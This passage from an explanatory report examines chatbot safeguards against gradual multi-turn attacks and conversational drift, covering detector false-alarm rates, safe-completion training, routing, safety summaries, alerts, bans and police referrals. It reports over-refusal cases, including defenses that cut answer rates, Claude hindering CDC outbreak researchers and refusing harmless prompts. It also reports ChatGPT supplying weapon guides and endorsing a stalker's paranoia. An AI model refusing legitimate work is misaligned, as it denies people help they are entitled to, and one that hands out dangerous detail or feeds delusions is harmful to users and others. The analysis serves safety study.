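The model playing the attacker can also refuse to write attacks. In preliminary tests, GPT-4 refused about 85% of such requests, so Owiredu-Ashley trained his own model. That model still refused three times in the main experiment, each time in a conversation with Gemini. Researchers who don't record these refusals may wrongly conclude that the chatbot resisted attacks that were never sent.

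### What a flag means when attacks are rare

In the Zscaler test, 41.7% of conversations are attacks, and 95.9% of the detector's flags are correct. The second number depends heavily on the first. If $r$ is the recall, $f$ the false-positive rate and $\pi$ the share of conversations that are attacks, the share of flags that are correct is:

$$P(\text{attack} \mid \text{flag}) = \frac{r\pi}{r\pi + f(1-\pi)}$$

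Suppose an operator runs the detector on a million conversations, and one in 1,000 is an attack. With a recall of 92.1%, it catches 921 of the 1,000 attacks. With a false-positive rate of 2.8%, it also flags about 28,000 of the 999,000 harmless conversations, so only about 3% of its flags are correct.

| Share of conversations that are attacks | Flags that are correct | False alarms per attack caught |
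|---|---|---|
| 41.7% (the Zscaler test) | 95.9% | 0.04 |
| 1 in 100 | 25% | 3 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3% | 30 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.3% | 300 |

All the shares below the first row are illustrative. Measuring them would require a representative sample of real traffic, with both failed and successful attacks labeled. The available counts are much narrower. The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes*, which relays a Wall Street Journal investigation, reports that hundreds of users had asked ChatGPT how to make poisons or biological weapons since the summer of 2025.

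That is on the order of one in a million of the roughly 800 million weekly users. But this figure covers only known cases on one subject, and it doesn't show how many of those users escalated gradually. The share for all attacks is probably higher, but it is unclear by how much.

If one conversation in 1,000 is an attack, the detector's false-positive rate would have to fall from 2.8% to about 0.09%, with no loss of recall, for half its flags to be correct. Even with most of its flags wrong, the detector is useful because it narrows a million conversations down to about 29,000, which an operator could pass to a slower, more accurate check. But it would be a poor basis for banning users automatically.

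The 2.8% false positive rate may also be very different for a particular group of users. Hu and colleagues report a single rate across all safe conversations. If every false positive fell on the 1,246 difficult examples, the detector would flag about 18% of them and no other safe conversations. A security researcher might then get frequent false alarms while most people got none.

Even if false alarms were spread evenly and each conversation had an independent 2.8% chance of one, a user would have about a 76% chance of at least one false alarm in 50 conversations.

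### Over-refusal in conversations

Defenses against multi-turn attacks can make a chatbot less helpful from the first message. Miah and colleagues tested two earlier defenses that also trained on multi-turn attacks, X-Guard and Red-Queen-Guard, on harmless but sensitive prompts. The undefended model fully answered 93.0% of the prompts, compared with 87.5% with X-Guard and 78.8% with Red-Queen-Guard. The extra refusals can't be a reaction to escalation, because each test had only one message.

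*Useless but Safe?* does test over-refusal in conversations, but it covers what happens after a first refusal. Neither test measures how often a chatbot refuses an honest user whose questions have gradually become more sensitive.

### Costs to legitimate users

In the best-known case from 2026, Claude's restrictions interfered with researchers at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) who were trying to work with information about a pathogen during a hantavirus outbreak, according to Digital Trends' summary of a Wall Street Journal report. The Next Web goes further and says that Claude "blocked" them.

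False alarms can be especially harmful during an outbreak, and the researchers were presumably people biology safeguards should not stop. But Digital Trends doesn't report how much work they lost or whether the safeguard reacted to one message or a whole conversation. The case is therefore evidence that biology safeguards can hinder legitimate research, but not that conversation-level safeguards cause more false alarms than other kinds.

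Ordinary customers have also complained that the newly released Claude Fable 5 refused harmless questions, as Claburn (2026) reported in *It blocked us at 'hello!' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts*. If a safeguard really blocked a greeting, gradual escalation probably wasn't the cause. The complaints also don't show how common the problem was.

Anthropic expects its safety filters to raise some false alarms. Its *Understanding Sonnet 4.5's API safety filters* advises programmers to log blocked requests, look for patterns in the false positives and automatically retry with the older Claude Sonnet 4. According to Anthropic's *Understanding Sonnet 4.5's safety filters*, people using the chatbot can continue the conversation with Sonnet 4, so one false alarm can leave an honest user with an older model for every later message.

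The same guide suggests avoiding biology and chemistry where possible in applications that don't need them. Refusal statistics will therefore understate the harm from false alarms, because users will have learned not to ask about these subjects.

False alarms are also hard to count when nobody can tell what the user intended. Anthropic's September 2026 report on misuse of its models described five cases of potentially dangerous biological research. According to Business Standard's *Anthropic says it blocked AI use linked to biological weapons research*, one researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks while planning experiments on bird flu.

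Anthropic called this research clearly dual use, meaning it could help scientists recognize dangerous natural strains or help someone create one. It listed the case under "malicious activity" and banned the accounts involved in all five cases. Yet it withheld the scientists' names because publicity could jeopardize legitimate research, Leong (2026) reports in *Anthropic Threat Report Exposes Attempts To Build Biological Weapons With Claude*.

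The conversation's place in the grid is therefore unclear, even after an investigation with far more evidence than a classifier receives. If the researcher was honest, the ban was a false alarm that did much more harm than a refused answer would have. If the researcher was dishonest, a test set that labeled the conversation "safe" would penalize a detector for correctly flagging it.

Anthropic and OpenAI seem to have weighed these costs differently. According to Leong, Anthropic's latest models, such as Fable 5, reject dual-use biology questions entirely. This avoids guessing the user's intent, but it also turns away honest researchers. The Decoder reports that OpenAI executives told staff that models shouldn't refuse too often, to avoid blocking health researchers. Some users who asked about poisons or biological weapons got step-by-step guides that, according to OpenAI employees, a high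 school biology student could follow.

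## What should a chatbot do when it cannot tell which one it is facing?

When a chatbot can't tell an attacker from an honest user, it can still withhold dangerous instructions from both. The man and the woman who asked which door lock is easiest to open could both get a reply that compares common locks without explaining how to get through them. The user's intent matters more afterward, when the company decides whether to ban the account, call the police, alert a relative or have the chatbot offer support, because the right choice for a burglar is wrong for someone in a crisis.

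These measures depend on different facts about the user. A ban or a call to the police depends mainly on whether he means to harm others, while an alert to a relative depends on whether he is in danger himself. An offer of support also depends on that, but it requires much less certainty, because an unneeded hotline number does him very little harm.

### Judging only the output

A company can read everything its chatbot writes, but it can only guess at a user's motives. Rules about output therefore rest on better evidence than rules about motives. With rules about output, an attacker also gains nothing by lying about why he is asking, and honest users don't have to justify themselves.

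Yuan and colleagues built safe-completion training on this idea. OpenAI's earlier policy required the model to refuse if a user seemed to want advice on wrongdoing. The newer policy depends on whether the reply would make a harmful act materially easier. For example, the model can answer a question about how car thieves work with a broad overview of well-known methods. It learns to choose among a full answer, a general answer without operational detail, and a polite refusal that gives a reason and suggests alternatives.

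The training reward, safety multiplied by helpfulness, favors a general overview when full instructions would be dangerous. Suppose full instructions score 0 for safety and 1 for helpfulness, a bare refusal scores 1 for safety and 0.1 for helpfulness, and a general overview scores 1 and 0.6. The rewards are 0, 0.1 and 0.6, so the model learns to give the overview. TRACE's cautious middle answer looks similar, but it depends on an estimate of the conversation's risk.

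Yuan and colleagues compared safe-completion training with refusal training in two otherwise identical versions of a model. Human reviewers rated 90% of the safe-completion version's replies safe, compared with 87% of the refusal-trained version's. In direct comparisons, they found the safe-completion reply more helpful 53% of the time and the other reply more helpful 30% of the time. The main gain was in helpfulness. Automated judges found the safe-completion version slightly less safe on openly malicious requests about illegal acts.

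When safe-completion models failed, their replies tended to be less dangerous. On prompts about biological risks, 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's unsafe replies posed moderate or high harm, compared with 42.7% for the older o3. But these two models differ in much more than their safety training.

*ALTSTEER* (2026) proposes a more conservative method that keeps the boundary between answering and refusing but adds explanations and constructive alternatives to refusals. This could help an honest user find another approach without giving an attacker more information.

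Output rules work less well when harm builds up over several replies, since ten general answers can add up to a procedure and ten kind remarks can confirm a delusion. Yuan and colleagues break down their main results by apparent intent and type of harm, but not by length of conversation, so the results don't show how well safe completion handles either problem.

A company could reduce the first problem by checking whether each new reply, combined with the earlier ones, makes a harmful act materially easier. This requires a safeguard that looks at the whole conversation, but it doesn't require guessing the user's motives. The check is less useful against a growing delusion. Activation capping may help more there, and it doesn't require guessing motives either.

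### Inferring the intent

A rule that ignores intent has to be strict enough for the worst user who might plausibly ask. If the information is dangerous enough, that means refusing honest researchers too. If a company could reliably identify attackers, it could give everyone else fuller answers.

The best reply also depends on what has gone wrong. An attacker should get less help, whereas someone in a crisis may need more attention, some gentle disagreement and contact with other people. If a chatbot only refuses a suicidal user, as it might an attacker, it withholds the dangerous information but leaves the person without support.

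OpenAI now combines both approaches, restricting some output for everyone and some based on signs of a user's intent. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026), the company announced on October 30 that ChatGPT would give less detail about past mass attacks, whatever the user's age or reason for asking. When a user's recent chats show warning signs of violence, ChatGPT will also be more careful with information that someone could misuse. OpenAI is working to apply the same stricter limits to users it predicts are under 18, even if their chats show no violent intent.

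A chatbot that infers intent will punish innocent users when it guesses wrong, and if attacks are rare, most of its flags will be wrong. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) compares the problem to testing for a rare disease and accepts that catching a useful share of unsafe conversations means tolerating some false positives.

Better guesses also require more surveillance, including reading earlier conversations and perhaps checking the user's age or collecting reports from other people. A user who wants to avoid suspicion may have to accept that a company analyzes a great deal of what he writes.

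### Routing and reminders to take a break

Some responses do little harm even if the chatbot has guessed wrong. In *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (September 2025), OpenAI announced that it would soon send some sensitive conversations to a reasoning model, which works through a problem before it answers. Signs of acute distress, for example, could trigger the switch, whichever model the user had chosen. By late October, OpenAI reported that it was rerouting sensitive conversations to safer models.

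OpenAI chose reasoning models because in its tests they followed safety guidelines more consistently and resisted adversarial prompts better. Routing could therefore help with both escalation and drift. An honest user might have to wait longer for a reply or lose the tone of a model he liked. The new model also still receives the earlier conversation, including any delusion the previous model endorsed.

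ChatGPT also shows reminders to take a break during long sessions. These require no judgment about the user, and they might interrupt a conversation like Allan Brooks's. They are unlikely to stop an attacker, who can dismiss a reminder or finish before one appears. OpenAI's announcements include no results on whether users stop when reminded.

### Safety summaries

Someone who takes a break may return in a new chat, where earlier warning signs are no longer part of the conversation. OpenAI's safety summaries, introduced in May 2026, carry some of these signs over as short factual notes. The company says the summaries are not general personalization or long-term memory.

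Suppose a user talks about wanting to hurt a colleague, then asks the next day when the office is usually empty. The question looks harmless in a new chat. If ChatGPT had a summary of the first conversation, it could decline to help plan a visit and try to calm the situation.

Mental health experts advised OpenAI on when to create a summary, how much earlier context to include and how long the model should consider it. The company keeps each summary for a limited time but doesn't say how long. So far it uses summaries only for serious risks of suicide, self-harm or harm to others, but it may later explore similar methods for biology and cybersecurity.

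OpenAI tested GPT-5.5 Instant, then ChatGPT's default model, across several conversations and reports that safe responses improved by 52% in cases of harm to others and by 39% in cases of suicide and self-harm. The baseline appears to be performance without the updates, but OpenAI doesn't state how often responses were safe at that baseline. The company ran these tests itself, on conversations it designed to imitate high-risk situations.

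We can still put an upper limit on each missing baseline. If the figures are relative increases, the harm-to-others baseline was at most about 66%, because a 52% increase from any higher rate would exceed 100%. By the same reasoning, the other baseline was at most about 72%. If OpenAI meant percentage points, both baselines were even lower. Either way, the model had failed to give the intended response in at least a third of the harm-to-others cases and more than a quarter of the others.

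OpenAI also scored the summaries themselves in more than 4,000 evaluations. They averaged 4.93 out of 5 for safety relevance and 4.34 for factuality. A factuality average of 4.34 could mean that most summaries had a trivial flaw, or that 78% scored 5 and 22% scored 2. An error in a summary can affect later conversations. If a summary records a novelist's murder plot as a real threat, ChatGPT may treat her next few chats with suspicion, and she may never find out why.

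### OpenAI's claims about long conversations

In August 2025, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards could weaken in long conversations. In October, it estimated that its latest models "maintained over 95% reliability" in such conversations. It based the test conversations on real-world scenarios and selected ones that were likely to make a model fail. The accompanying chart covered users who asked for instructions for self-harm or suicide.

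That is a demanding test of one problem, but OpenAI doesn't say how many conversations it used, how long they were or what counted as reliable. If 95% is the share of conversations without a failure, one in 20 failed. If it is the share of safe replies and failures are independent, a 50-reply conversation would have a 92% chance of at least one failure.

The result also provides little evidence about natural drift, because users who ask for instructions are making requests a model would normally refuse. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) includes tests that more closely resemble drift, but it doesn't report results for long conversations separately. The table shows the share of replies that did not break OpenAI's rules, according to automated judges.

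| Test | August 2025 model | October 2025 model |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional reliance on the chatbot | 50.7% | 97.6% |
| Delusions, psychosis or mania | 27.3% | 92.6% |
| Self-harm intent | 87.4% | 93.3% |
| Self-harm instructions | 80.5% | 89.0% |

The first two rows show large improvements, but OpenAI built these tests around cases its existing models handled badly, so almost any new set of replies would probably have looked better, as with DelusionEval. Clinicians who reviewed replies to difficult mental health conversations found 39% fewer undesired responses than from GPT-4o, but they agreed with one another on whether a reply was desirable only 71% to 77% of the time, depending on the subject.

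heise online's *ChatGPT* questions why OpenAI compared its new model with GPT-4o in one case and with the earlier GPT-5 in another. The choice makes it hard to tell how much of the improvement clinicians would have seen between the August and October versions.

According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025), the company's tests for sensitive situations typically use very long conversations that already contain bad replies from older models. The tests therefore measure whether a new model can recover from those replies, which is useful if OpenAI switches models partway through a chat, but not whether the new model would have avoided the same mistakes if it had written all the replies itself.

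Some of the progress was lost in November, when OpenAI released GPT-5.1 Instant, which scored slightly worse than the October model on mental health and emotional reliance. In February 2026, OpenAI announced new tests that simulate extended mental health conversations, which might come closer to showing how drift begins.

In an October 2025 assessment of ChatGPT, the nonprofit Common Sense Media warned that AI "becomes less safe during extended conversations" with teenagers. In November it published a broader assessment with Stanford Medicine's Brainstorm Lab. According to Dupré's *Report Finds That Leading Chatbots Are a Disaster for Teens*, the assessment covered ChatGPT, Google's Gemini, Meta AI and Anthropic's Claude. The chatbots did somewhat better on single, explicit prompts, but Common Sense Media found that their safeguards "degraded dramatically" in longer, more realistic conversations.

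This doesn't directly contradict OpenAI's 95%, because the testers looked at mental health support in general, while OpenAI looked at requests for instructions. A chatbot could refuse every such request and still fail to notice that a teenager was becoming seriously ill.

### Alerting another person

In May 2026, OpenAI began to roll out Trusted Contact, which can alert another person when a user may be at risk. *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) explains that an adult user can name one other adult, who has a week to accept. If automated monitoring later detects a serious risk of self-harm, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact and suggests ways to start a conversation with that person. Trained staff then review the case and decide whether to send a notice.

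OpenAI aims to finish the review in under an hour. In the notice, it tells the contact that self-harm came up in a worrying way and encourages them to check in, but shares no chat details. The company admits that a notice may not always reflect what the user is going through. Because the user chose the contact in advance, a mistaken notice is easier to justify than an unexpected call to a relative, though it could still embarrass the user or damage a relationship.

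The feature can't help people who don't know it exists. When testers at NPR (2026) asked ChatGPT about it, it first suggested they were thinking of another app. OpenAI didn't offer the feature at sign-up or support it in voice chats. The company reported "good adoption" without giving numbers. Psychologist Jennifer Lockman told NPR that people who are seriously considering suicide often believe they are a burden, which may make them reluctant to name anyone. She saw possible benefits but wanted research on whether the feature saves lives.

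Psychiatrists quoted in NDTV's *ChatGPT's New 'Duty To Warn'* doubt that an automated system can match a therapist's judgment about when to involve someone else. NDTV also warns that users may stop being honest if they expect an alert. That would harm them and remove the warning signs the system depends on.

OpenAI offers similar alerts to parents who link their account to a teenager's. For Common Sense Media's *ChatGPT for Teens*, testers created more than a dozen new linked accounts and openly discussed suicide, self-harm or disordered eating for up to an hour, but received no alerts. In separate tests that ran for weeks on older accounts, they received four alerts, one three days after the first crisis-level message.

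Common Sense Media concludes that alerts seem to depend on accumulated history rather than on how serious a message is. If so, the system can miss a teenager who openly describes a crisis for the first time, which is the opposite of a turn-level safeguard's weakness. A safeguard should therefore check both the history and each message on its own.

But the test doesn't establish that history caused the difference. OpenAI told the testers that accounts must be linked for about three hours before alerts work, and some of the new accounts had not been linked that long. The new accounts were also free, while at least some of the older ones were paid.

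Chance may also have played a part. The older accounts produced four alerts from 792 prompts that experts had judged serious, or about one in 200. If each serious message had that same chance of triggering an alert, independent of earlier messages, twelve new accounts with 20 such messages each would produce no alerts about 30% of the time. The alert system would still be very poor, but the reason would be that it missed nearly all serious messages, regardless of what came before them.

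### Bans and police referrals

Wrong guesses do the most harm when a company bans a user or contacts the police. In summer 2025, OpenAI staff met to decide when to report users, according to Mint's *OpenAI ignored employee pleas to report a violent ChatGPT user*, relaying Wall Street Journal reporting. The company typically referred about 15 to 30 cases a year. Investigators wanted to report far more, while the legal team argued for more privacy. OpenAI also pointed to the distress an unexpected police visit can cause a young person and their family.

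Two of the cases show how hard the choice is. A Texas teenager spent hours role-playing a shooting at his own school with ChatGPT. OpenAI did not report him, and the employees knew of no violence by him since. The company also decided not to report Jesse Van Rootselaar, whose descriptions of gun violence had worried staff. In February 2026, Van Rootselaar allegedly killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI says it would report that account today.

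ChatGPT didn't need to know whether the Texas teenager was serious in order to stop helping with the role-play. An output rule would have been enough to decide how to reply, but not what to do about the police.

OpenAI says it made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026. Over a full year, that would be at least 25 times the earlier rate. Bot Mutiny notes that the company gave no breakdown, so the increase doesn't show how many referrals prevented harm or how many sent police to an innocent person's home.

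Anthropic faces the same choice. According to an arrest report described in Tech Times UK's *Think Your AI Conversations Are Private?* (2026), Claude's safety systems flagged a Florida woman's alleged threats against a sheriff's office. Human review followed, and the police became involved. *Anthropic Reports User to the Police* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that she faces a felony charge. Anthropic had not confirmed the case. If she was using Claude as a diary, as the Tech Times headline puts it, she may not have expected anyone else to read her messages.

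Human reviewers can also be too lenient. IBTimes UK's *Woman Says ChatGPT Helped Her 'Mentally Unstable' Stalker Find Her* covers a lawsuit over a man who turned to ChatGPT after a breakup. The woman suing alleges that it endorsed his paranoia and that he used it to write defamatory reports about her. OpenAI's systems allegedly flagged his account, but a human reviewer restored it after a brief suspension. Police later arrested him over alleged bomb threats and an assault.

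If these allegations are true, the conversation began as natural drift and ended with a user who meant harm. He needed help with his delusions, and his former girlfriend needed protection from him. A system that had to label him either an attacker or a vulnerable user would have missed one of these needs.

### What users give up in privacy

Any response that uses a longer history requires someone to keep or analyze it. In *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?*, Christakis (2026) argues that chatbot companies disclose too little about sharing data with outside firms, including for safety audits. Users typically can't find out who may see their conversations or what protections apply. OpenAI may keep a copy of even a temporary ChatGPT conversation for up to 30 days for safety purposes.

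OpenAI is trying to reduce this conflict for some business customers. Help Net Security's *OpenAI previews privacy-focused system for detecting AI misuse* (2026) describes Private Safety Processing, which looks for patterns across related requests instead of judging each one separately. Automated systems analyze the content, and OpenAI's staff receive only a limited signal about the type of suspected misuse.

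This protects privacy better than letting staff read the conversations, but it makes mistakes harder to correct. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to monitor for AI misuse* points out that OpenAI has said little about false positives. A customer who appeals can choose to share relevant information with the company, so an innocent customer may have to reveal private material to prove the system wrong.

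### How sure is sure enough?

The certainty a response requires depends on what it can prevent and what it costs when the guess is wrong. Let $p$ be the probability that the user poses or faces the suspected danger, $B$ the benefit of acting if he does, and $C$ the cost of acting if he doesn't. Acting is worthwhile when the expected benefit exceeds the expected cost:

$$pB > (1-p)C \quad\text{or}\quad p > \frac{C}{B+C}$$

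If a hotline message would do 99 units of good when the risk is real and 1 unit of harm when it isn't, ChatGPT should offer it whenever the probability of real risk exceeds 1%. If a ban would do 50 units of good or 50 units of harm, the company should be more than 50% sure before imposing it. Nobody can measure these values precisely, but different responses need different thresholds. A chatbot that is unsure can withhold dangerous detail and offer support immediately, while the company waits for stronger evidence before it bans or reports anyone.

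| Response | Use against escalation | Use against drift | Cost of a wrong guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe completion | Withholds dangerous detail, but may miss a procedure spread over many replies | Helps when curiosity leads to dangerous detail, less when agreement feeds a delusion | An honest expert gets a less useful answer |
| Routing to a reasoning model | May resist manipulation better | May respond more carefully to distress | A slower reply or an unwanted change of tone |
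| Break reminder | Very little | May interrupt a long session | A brief annoyance |
| Safety summary | Can link violent intent in one chat to a request in another | Can carry signs of a crisis into a new chat | Unjustified caution in later chats, and some loss of privacy |
| Trusted Contact or parental alert | None | Can bring in someone who knows the user | Embarrassment or family conflict; after a missed warning, no outside help |
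| Account ban | Stops the attacker until he finds another account | Ends the harmful conversation, but may also cut off support | An honest user loses access; a wrongly restored account can help someone do harm |
| Police referral | May prevent violence | Relevant if the user becomes a danger to others | A frightening visit or an arrest; after a missed threat, possibly deaths |
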